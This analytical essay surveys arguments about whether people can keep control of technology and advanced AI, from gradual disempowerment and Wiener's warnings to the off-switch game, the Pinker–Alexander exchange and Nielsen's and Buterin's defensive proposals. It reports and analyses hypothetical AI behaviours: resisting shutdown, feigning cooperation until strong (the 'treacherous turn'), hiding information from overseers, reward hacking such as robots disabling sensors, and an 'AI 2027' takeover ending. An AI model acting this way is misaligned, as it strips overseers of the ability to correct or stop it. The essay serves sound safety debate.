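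The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. People partly bring this about on purpose, for example by voting or going on strike. But these systems also can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably skilled and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is a large part of why they serve people well, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

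The economy needs people because they earn wages by working and then spend them. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the United States, and around 60% of national income pays for labour. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer is paid for work too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other tasks. AI might do nearly all mental work more cheaply than people, including the work in any new jobs that appear.

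Competition would then push firms to hand decisions over to AI, since those that kept strict human oversight would be slower and have higher costs than their rivals. People would also stop training for jobs that AI seemed likely to take, which would make the change come sooner. As wages shrank, people would have less money to spend, and firms learn what people want from their spending.

People might still live comfortably on welfare payments or investments while losing their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay in the early years would not prove that people are safe.

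Ideas have historically needed human minds to spread, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot fell into a moody, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Conversations that users posted and newspaper articles about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users could then get some other companies' models to behave like Sydney with only a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the persona spread partly because machines could reproduce it so easily.

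States have depended on their people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats them risks losing revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI businesses paid most of the taxes and AI systems did the policing, governments could lose much of their reason to care about voters, even if elections continued.

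Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another can shift the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody starves, but citizens become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken the taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues believe that this loss of control could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, though they think people can still intervene. They suggest measuring how many major decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mainly as stopgaps, because companies or countries that comply give up some profit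 and so are tempted to evade the limits and resume competing.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Many economists would question the first step. Andreessen makes their point most boldly, writing that in a properly free market, comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because each hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. Similarly, people could still have something worth doing even if AI were better than them at everything.

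But comparative advantage does not guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. If a machine types equally well for ten cents an hour, no employer will pay a secretary much more than that for typing. The lawyer also hires help because her hours are limited, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system. Human work will therefore keep more of its value if chips and electricity stay scarce and expensive.

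Jedlička instead objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. In it, each loss of influence leads only to further loss, and people watch their society slide toward disaster without seriously opposing it. In real societies, people interpret what is happening and organise against it. Their expectations can also change the outcome, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money and so make it fail. A forecast that AI will take everyone's job could likewise provoke strikes or new laws before AI is able to take those jobs. Jedlička calls a rupture of this kind a *social singularity*.

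This is a good criticism of any forecast that treats disempowerment as the natural end of current trends. It is less fair to the paper's own proposals, which are a form of organised resistance. The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works while employers need the strikers, so workers who act early have power they may lack later. Conflict is also a poor substitute for control, and Jedlička, who expects major conflict, does not promise that it will end well.

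A third possibility is that some people stay in charge because they own the machines. Arnet similarly thinks technological power is gathering in governments and corporations. Everyone else would then depend on the owners' goodwill. Arnet draws on the philosophical idea that freedom requires more than kind treatment, since a slave with a permissive master is still a slave. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners would be secure. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was very strong at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

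### Contingency, refusal and Hanania's reply

Opponents of the view that technology develops beyond anyone's control often start by pointing to the role of chance. Kelly compares the development of technology to evolution, and the biologist Jerry Coyne replied in a review that evolution depends on accidents and does not follow a fixed course. Zimmerman uses this to argue that technology's course is not fixed either. This argument counts against a fixed destination, but a course that depends on accidents gives people no more control than a fixed one.

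Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's image of an open door, which gives people a larger role. An invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through, so they act both when they invent something and when they adopt it. The image leaves out the pressure in the two-firm race, where refusing a technology puts a firm at a disadvantage if its rival is already adopting it. The question is whether people have ever refused a technology despite such pressure.

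In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, although Concorde and its Soviet rival were already making test flights. Congress thus withdrew from a technological race while its rivals continued. Judging by Concorde, which never earned back its development costs, the decision cost the US little.

Andreessen himself offers a case with more money at stake, civilian nuclear power. He blames the Precautionary Principle for stopping it and calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The principle broadly holds that people should hold back from a technology that might do serious harm, even before the harm is certain. If he is right, public caution defeated a valuable technology with a powerful industry behind it. Rising construction costs also did much to end the American building programme, and France went on building. Still,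 the strong version of autonomous technology cannot easily explain either case. The weak version is consistent with both, because refusing was easier when rivals gained no decisive advantage from it.

The commentator Richard Hanania argues that it makes no sense to insist on control over the kind of world technology creates, because humans never had it. His *Humans Were Never in Control* (2026), subtitled "Stop demanding the impossible", answers the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had imagined a future in which AI goes well and the economy grows a hundredfold or more, yet most people have little to look forward to. Piper thinks people ought to use such powerful AI to build a world they are eager to live in.

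Hanania is right that nobody controls technology if control means planning the whole course of history. Nobody planned the industrial revolution. But people can influence a particular technology, as Congress did with the airliner, and many decisions of that size may be enough to fulfill Piper's hope. Hanania's premise also contradicts Andreessen's claim that people "have been" the masters of technology, at least if Andreessen means that people steered it collectively.

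Gradual disempowerment is still a worry even if nobody was ever in control. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people largely because the institutions needed them, so they could accept that people have seldom steered their societies on purpose. If people never had control, they have depended even more on being needed, and they will have little to fall back on if AI removes that need.

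## The case that advanced AI could escape human control, and the reply

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every machine did what its user asked. An older fear is what researchers call *loss of control*, in which machines act against people's wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. People would then lose operator control as well as collective steering, and AI would be an exception to the rule that tools have only the purposes people give them.

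### Wiener's warning and Samuel's answer

In May 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*. He wanted to refute the common belief that a machine can produce only what its designer puts into it. His example was a draughts program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM, which improved with practice until it could beat him.

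Wiener returned to such machines in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). According to *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, he thought a machine could learn to outplay its designer, even without anything like a human mind, if the possible moves were known, a clear rule scored them, and the machine could adjust its play to score higher.

In 1960, Wiener worried that a machine might act on a badly stated purpose faster than people could correct it. He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the scoring rule left out something the country cared about, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country. He wrote that when people can't interfere with a machine in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

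Samuel published a reply in *Science* that September, under the same title with "A Refutation" added. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

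Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's warning did not depend on one. Wiener liked to cite Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a broom keeps fetching water, as the apprentice told it to, and floods the house. The subsidiary intentions Samuel described could cause trouble too. A machine told to keep a reservoir full might work out that it has to stay switched on, even if no programmer had thought of that.

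The computing pioneer Alan Turing had already gone further than Wiener. In a talk in Manchester in 1951, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people's feeble powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC broadcast the same year, he mentioned that people might keep machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Much of the later dispute is about whether people could still turn the machines off.

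### From goals to power

The modern argument for expecting loss of control has four steps:

1. Very capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Training does not reliably set which goals they pursue.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve for a system that keeps its power and avoids being switched off.
4. A system much more capable than people could succeed in doing this.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed much of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave his own version in *Human Compatible* (2019). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drew the bleakest conclusion from it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

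A system has a "goal" here if it chooses actions because they lead to a certain result and tries another route when the first is blocked, whether or not it has feelings. A chess program pursues checkmate in this sense. Companies have a commercial reason to build AI agents that pursue goals, because customers have little use for an agent that gives up at the first error message. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to get around obstacles, and that people may one day be among those obstacles.

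The second step depends on how engineers make modern AI. They use an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers by tiny amounts until the system's behaviour scores well. They do not write down the system's goals as Samuel wrote his program's rules. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow such systems rather than craft them. A high score shows that the behaviour was good in training, but several different goals could have produced that behaviour.

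Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program to play a video game in which a character runs through obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the program became very good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. The program had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same score as going for the coin.

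Wiener feared that people would give a machine the wrong purpose, but these researchers rewarded what they wanted and still got a program that did something else. Both problems occur in practice. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* also mentions simulated creatures that "learned to walk" by exploiting errors in the simulator's physics, and robots that disabled their own sensors to avoid detecting more work.

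Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, including a taste for sugar, which supplied energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. The comparison is imperfect because evolution can't look ahead, whereas engineers can notice an unwanted habit and retrain the system. But engineers can correct only what they notice, and a fault like the one in the coin game stays hidden until circumstances change.

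The third step, usually called *instrumental convergence*, is that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if it has no survival instinct.

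Still, something useful may not be worth the trouble. A program that books restaurant tables would gain almost nothing by taking over the electricity grid and would risk a great deal by trying. The third step is therefore much more convincing for ambitious, open-ended goals than for small ones. Bostrom replies that even a modest goal can become open-ended if a machine tries to make its success as certain as possible. A machine that has to produce exactly a million paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recount the paperclips. One of the main points in dispute is whether training produces machines that behave this way or machines that stop when a job is done well enough.

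Finally, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI published as an introduction to its views, argues that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Its example is the board game Go, in which programs took about a year to get from never beating the best professionals to never losing to them. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and, after three days of playing against itself, won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Russell makes a broader comparison with gorillas, which are stronger than humans but whose survival now depends on human decisions.

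Bostrom adds that good behaviour may not show that a system is safe. A system that had the wrong goals and understood its position would cooperate while it was weak, since resistance would get it switched off or retrained, and would turn on people only when it could win. He calls this the *treacherous turn*. The idea is logically sound, but it makes the argument hard to test, because an obedient machine could be trustworthy or could be waiting until it is strong enough to win. To tell which, researchers would have to look inside the machine or catch it misbehaving when it believed nobody was watching.

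The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that people will prevent extremely powerful AI from destroying humanity by giving it human values. They expect AI systems to seek power and form goals that conflict with human ones, and they consider the record of existing methods for preventing this uninspiring.

People who accept all four steps draw different conclusions. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they call for governments to intervene aggressively. Russell thinks engineers can avoid the danger by designing machines that have a reason of their own to let people switch them off.

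### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, tested that idea mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a machine tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose an AI assistant is deciding whether to cancel a week of its user's meetings so she can finish a report. There is a 60% chance that this would please her, worth +10, and a 40% chance that it would cause a disaster at work, worth -20. Only she knows which is true.

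| What the machine does | If cancelling is good (0.6) | If cancelling is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels at once | +10 | -20 | -2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the user decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Cancelling at once is worth 0.6 × 10 minus 0.4 × 20, or -2 on average. If the machine waits, the user allows the good cancellation and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The machine does best by leaving her in control of the switch because she has information it needs, so it defers to her even though nobody programmed it to obey.

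This reason disappears when the machine is certain. If it knows that cancelling is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and at most 10 by asking. If the user wrongly refuses one time in ten, asking is worth only 9.

A machine can stop deferring before it is completely certain. Suppose the user makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, letting her decide is then worth 4.6, far better than the alternatives. If the probability that cancelling is good rises from 0.6 to 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and letting her decide is worth 8.45, so the machine does slightly better by ignoring her. Her judgement is as good as before, but the machine gains less from it. Yudkowsky has raised a similar objection to Russell's proposal, arguing that a machine that has learned all it can about what people want no longer has a reason to defer to them.

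A machine that ignores a shutdown command may do little harm if it is right about what people want, but it is much more dangerous if it is confident and wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that errors in how programmers describe human values can remove a machine's reason to obey a shutdown command.

The game also assumes that the machine cares only about the user's interests. Suppose training instead produces a machine that values finished reports. Cancelling the meetings is then worth 10 to it, whether or not she wants them cancelled. If it lets her decide, she will stop it 40% of the time, so waiting is worth only 6. The machine does better by cancelling before she can answer. Russell's design gives a good reason to doubt that power-seeking is inevitable, but engineers can use it only if they can control what a machine learns to care about. According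 to the second step of the argument, they cannot.

### Andreessen's "category error"

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, four months before the manifesto. He and Casado discussed the essay on the firm's podcast, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), and argued that the free market should decide AI's future. Andreessen regards hostility to technology as a familiar pattern. Weeks after the essay appeared, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that outsiders had spent years dismissing the industry's products as trivial and then began to call them "pure evil".

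In the essay, Andreessen rejects the argument at its first step, calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error is giving something a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as a colour to Tuesday. Andreessen argues that animals want to survive because evolution shaped them in a struggle for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

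His point about evolution is strong. Animals that did not fight for their lives left fewer descendants, but language models have no such history. Developers keep the versions that do as users ask, and customers abandon products that ignore them. If selection shapes machines as it shaped animals, it has so far favoured machines that are useful to people. It is a mistake to expect AI to want power simply because clever humans often do.

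But the argument for loss of control does not assume that AI is alive. Guided missiles are not alive, yet they turn to follow a target. Russell's coffee robot avoids being switched off because that would stop it from completing its task, and it needs no evolved instinct to do so. Andreessen also spoke in 2026 of "armies" of AI workers, which would be of little use if they could not pursue goals. He could still say that these goals come from people, which is Samuel's position. The dispute would then be about whether training reliably gives machines the goals people intend.

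The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered Andreessen within days in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He agreed with much of the essay, including its enthusiasm for technology and its distrust of clumsy regulation, but complained that Andreessen had not engaged with the possibility that people will fail to control their models. Saying that people build and control AI does not settle whether they will stay in control. Patel pointed out that the engineers who built the nuclear plant at Chernobyl did not want it to melt down, and that AI may become more powerful than any human.

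Chernobyl shows that people can lose control of a machine that has no goals. Misaligned AI is a special danger because it might also work against the people trying to regain control, for instance by hiding information from them, which a damaged reactor cannot do.

Andreessen also complained that believers in AI catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. This is a fair criticism of the treacherous turn, at least while researchers can't see what goals a system has, but it is less fair to the rest of the argument. The coin game tested whether training sets the intended goal, and researchers can give AI agents a chance to avoid shutdown and see whether they take it. Andreessen's own claim that humans "will always be" the masters of technology is also hard to test, because people can only ever confirm it up to the present.

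His other objection was about motives. He compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. In his view, some AI companies want rules that will keep out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many of the people warning about AI have nothing to gain from such rules. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of whom worked at universities and had no ties to a company. More than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently powerless. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. The survey is good evidence that the fear is sincere but weaker evidence that it is correct, since AI researchers have no track record of predicting such outcomes.

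### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who wrote that reply, is also one of the best-known defenders of the case for alarm. In September 2026 he challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic, to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He accepted that AI has real dangers but called most doom scenarios preposterous. The two then argued in long letters.

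Pinker first argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He writes that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, a machine could be brilliant at mathematics and still be bad at escaping human control. He mainly denies that a more capable system could escape.

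Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs only the ordinary observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good reason for it to do so just below the human level.

Alexander also criticizes Pinker's record of predictions about AI. In 2022 both took part in a discussion, part of which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Models then failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would answer these correctly, while Pinker, by Alexander's account, guessed that they would not. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out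 that a person who was alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. Later models answered such questions easily, and Alexander points out that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

This record is strong evidence against using AI's present mistakes to predict its limits, but it doesn't refute Pinker's claim that intelligence has many parts. Alexander replies that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. He cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and says that AI models that translate better also write better sonnets and forecast politics better. The comparison between AI models is weaker evidence than it seems, because newer models usually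 have more data and computing power for every task, so all their scores would rise even if the skills were unrelated. But Alexander's argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing, because a machine that was better than people at programming, persuasion and planning would be hard to control even if it were bad at other tasks.

Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss. Even a superintelligence could not discover by thought alone whether a new drug works, and would have to wait for results. This makes an overnight takeover through an unforeseen invention less likely. The need for experiments is less of an obstacle to a machine that only has to break into computers or mislead its supervisors, because people have already written a great deal about both.

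Other sceptics doubt that intelligence gives as much power as the argument assumes. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asked how the physicist Stephen Hawking would get a reluctant cat into a carrier. Hawking's vastly greater intelligence would not have helped him much. Richard Hanania has argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, which led to an email discussion with Pinker that Hanania published as *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*. Weather forecasting is an example of diminishing returns, because small errors in the first measurements grow so quickly that even a huge increase in computing power adds only a few days of useful forecast.

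These examples show that a cleverer mind doesn't win every contest, but they are weaker evidence about contests in which the cleverer side can prepare. Humans design the houses that cats live in, for example, and a vet can usually get a cat into a carrier. The outcome of a contest with an advanced AI would depend a good deal on what people had already connected it to.

### Would a clever machine want power?

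Pinker also argues, as Andreessen does, that alarm about AI confuses intelligence with the urge to dominate. In the 2022 discussion he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". He had argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the two go together in humans because evolution produced both, and that nothing links them in a machine.

A reader who admired Pinker's books objected in the comments on that discussion that he had missed instrumental convergence. The objection is sound but limited. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not come with any particular desire, but he finds this alarming. If a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, its intelligence would not make it kind, and it might seek power as a means to whatever goal it had.

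Pinker also objects in *Enlightenment Now* that the machine in these stories is clever enough to take over the world, yet stupid enough to turn everyone into paperclips because it misunderstood an order to make some. Experience partly supports him, since language models are good at working out what a vague request means. Wiener's fear of a machine that takes every instruction literally doesn't describe them well.

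But a machine could understand that its developers meant something else by their training and still pursue the goal it had acquired, just as a person who uses contraception may know what evolution "designed" sex for and not care. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody that scores the two men's letters, describes Alexander as believing that machines can have goals their builders did not intend, through faulty generalisation and shortcuts to rewards. The paperclip story may be right that this is possible, but it is a poor guide to how it would happen.

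### Chips, electricity and the odds of doom

AI needs chips and electricity, which people supply. According to Robbins, Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand power over to the machines. Pinker has a good point about the present. A machine that killed the people who run power stations would soon run out of electricity, so a system intelligent enough to plan a takeover should also be able to predict that it would fail.

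The scenario "AI 2027", which Alexander co-wrote in 2025, answers this. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a reply published on 23 November, opens with the scenario's "race" ending. In that ending, the AI waits until people believe they have solved the alignment problem, and it brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. It covers land with factories and solar panels, and only then, in 2030, when it no longer needs human workers, does it kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In this story people lose control before the attack, when they let machines run the industries that keep machines going. A society that kept essential industries in human hands would keep Pinker's insurance, though its companies would face pressure to automate them.

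The scenario is frightening partly because it is so detailed, but each detail is another thing that has to happen for it to come true. Pinker made a related complaint in 2023, accusing people who fear extinction by AI of building a chain of abstract reasoning from "one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023).

Suppose each of the four steps from goals to power has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 70% each the result is 24%, and at 50% it is about 6%. Someone can therefore find every step more likely than not and still think the conclusion unlikely. But the steps would have to be very doubtful for the danger to be negligible, and people may lose control in ways this argument leaves out.

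By Pinker's account, Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker, quoted by Robbins, calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". He gets some support from the differing estimates of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, but that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but there is no comparable record for superintelligent machines.

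But if nobody can measure the risk, nobody can show that it is small either. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, a conversation with Lehmann (2026), Kaplan likewise rejects the predictions of doom but still sees real risks in AI. Robbins reports that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. Alexander would limit computing power, while Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause. Such payments work when the damage leaves somebody able to sue, so the choice between these policies depends on how seriously one takes the possibility of an irreversible loss of control.

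Cegłowski opened his sceptical talk with a case in which people calculated the risk of a catastrophe. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere by making nitrogen atoms fuse. Physicists at Los Alamos worked out how much energy the reaction would release and whether it could sustain itself, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski explains that they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Engineers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a trained system will have, so neither Alexander's one-in-three estimate nor Andreessen's claim that humans will "always" be masters of technology can be based on a similar calculation.

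## The case that people can stay in control, but only by working at it

We can't calculate whether people will keep control of technology, but we can work out what keeping it would require. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann tried to do this in 1955. He had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. Andreessen lists him among the manifesto's patron saints but leaves out the conditions he attached to his optimism.

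### Von Neumann on surviving technology

Von Neumann wrote *Can We Survive Technology?* for a *Fortune* magazine series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980". Most of the other contributors matched the title's optimistic tone, according to The Free Press, but von Neumann described a crisis. *Fortune*'s editors called his outlook "constructive pessimism".

He argued that people had mostly used faster machines to work over a larger area rather than to finish sooner, because human reactions and habits change little. For about 150 years, industrial countries eased the resulting tensions by spreading across more of the world. By 1955 the effects of technology spanned the globe, and there was nowhere left to expand.

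He thought abundant energy, automation and climate control would all be useful, but that each could also serve as a weapon. For example, a thin layer of coloured dust could melt an ice field and warm a cold region, and the same knowledge would let one country wreck another's weather. He concluded that the most useful technologies are often the most dangerous, because the same power makes them useful and dangerous.

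Von Neumann called banning the worst technologies a "pseudosolution". Technologies share so much science, he argued, that nobody can suppress one for long without suppressing them all. When governments tried to separate military research from open research, their secrets lasted perhaps five years. A ban would also reward whoever broke it, so a worldwide authority would have to enforce it. But if countries could agree on an authority that strong, they would already have solved the problem that made the ban necessary.

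He would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the revulsion against it would last. That left only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought nobody could write the recipe in advance, but people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence. He took some hope from history, since humanity had come through similar tests "after varying amounts of trouble".

Andreessen also writes that change "only happens on the margin", which is similar to the small decisions von Neumann calls for. But von Neumann says those decisions have to be correct, and people make them correctly by looking for dangers early, which is the risk management that Andreessen opposes.

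Von Neumann's case against bans is too sweeping. The ban on refrigerants that damage the ozone layer has lasted for decades because other chemicals cool a room just as well. His argument is much stronger when the benefit and the danger come from the same ability. For example, a program that finds weak points in a bank's software is equally useful to the bank and to a thief.

He also thought energy might be free within a few decades and people would probably be altering the climate on purpose by then. Neither happened. He had warned readers that most first guesses about how technology will change society are wrong.

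### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, explained why wrong first guesses about a technology are so hard to correct. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they find out, so many homes and businesses rely on it that change is slow and expensive. This problem is called the *Collingridge dilemma*. Hughes's idea of momentum covers only the second part, the difficulty of changing a technology once people rely on it.

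In the early 1900s, a British royal commission on motor cars heard a great deal about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads, a problem that tar soon solved. Nobody could have told the commission that cars would also lead to smog and out-of-town shopping centres. By the time people knew about those effects, they had built their cities around the car.

Collingridge did not expect people to become much better at prediction, so he advised them to favour technologies they could correct with little loss if problems appeared. For example, a town might choose between heating its homes from one large plant or from many small units. If all goes well, the plant is worth 10 to the town and the small units are worth 8. If the technology proves harmful, the town loses 40 with the plant, which is hard to replace, but only 2 with the small units, which it can scrap. On average, the small units are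 the better choice if the chance of harm is above 5%.

But the town doesn't know the chance of harm. If it assumes 1% and builds the plant when the true figure is 20%, it gets 0 on average instead of 6. If it assumes 20% and buys the small units when the true figure is 1%, it gets 7.9 instead of 9.5. Wrongly choosing the plant loses 6 on average, compared with 1.6 for wrongly choosing the small units, so a town that has no idea of the risk has good reason to choose the flexible option. If the possible loss were smaller, the plant could be the better choice. Competition makes flexibility harder to choose, because a firm that pays for it may lose to one that doesn't, as in the two-firm race.

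### Making safety keep up with power

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on AI for several years, later wondered whether he should have, and considered taking his book about neural networks offline. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he builds on von Neumann's essay and asks how a society can supply enough safety to match the power it gains.

Aviation is an encouraging example. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, complained in October 2023 that Andreessen's manifesto ignored the rules that make aeroplanes so safe. In *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, Marcus calls himself a techno-optimist too, but by this he means working for a good future rather than declaring one inevitable. Aviation safety has had some unusual advantages, however. Airlines lose customers if their planes crash, and investigators have been able to learn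 from each crash how to prevent the next.

Nielsen worries about technologies that offer no such second chance. He argues that as knowledge grows, ordinary people and small groups can do more good and more harm. Anders Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, but he was no threat to humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone but failed to get them. Nielsen asks what people like these could do with the tools of the future. He uses the term *recipe for ruin* for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe.

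Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today. Nielsen thinks that somebody will probably find one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He points out that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. This is good evidence that experts can overlook a terrible possibility, but it does not show that a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen admits that people's views on this rest largely on intuition. He suggests that physicists have a feeling for how much may still be undiscovered in the physical world, and that economists often lack it.

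Nielsen's next point applies even if engineers solve misalignment. An AI system that did exactly what its user asked would obey the cult Aum Shinrikyo as readily as it would obey a hospital. Every user could have complete control of their own system while society as a whole lost the ability to prevent a disaster. He concludes that the fundamental issue is how much power AI confers, not whether people control it.

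Obedience is not enough to make powerful AI safe, but people would be much worse off without it. If a dangerous machine obeys somebody, the police can arrest that person and a court can order the developer to withdraw the product, but these methods are useless if it obeys nobody.

### Building the defences first

Nielsen notes that the same invention can be ruinous in one society and harmless in another. A germ that would devastate one population may barely affect another that is already immune. The order in which people invent things therefore matters. In 2002 Bostrom proposed that societies delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a strategy he called *differential technological development*.

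Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this into a programme in his essay "My techno-optimism", published six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has made life enormously better and that delaying it does harm. But he thinks people should choose its direction as well as its speed, and should first develop technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. He calls this *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired Buterin for combining ideas that people usually see as opposed.

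Buterin also wants defences that work without a powerful central authority, because such an authority could become a threat. He mentions Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and so helped its people govern themselves.

Some defensive technologies avoid half of the Collingridge dilemma. A school that filters its air does not need to predict which germ will come next, and it can remove the filters if they don't help. This makes Buterin's proposal attractive to people who disagree about the future.

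But many protective technologies also help attackers. A country with a good missile shield is safer, but it can also attack first with less fear of retaliation. Nielsen thinks there may also be dangers that no defence can stop, and that people could then protect themselves only by suppressing the research that leads to them. Von Neumann thought people could not suppress such research for long.

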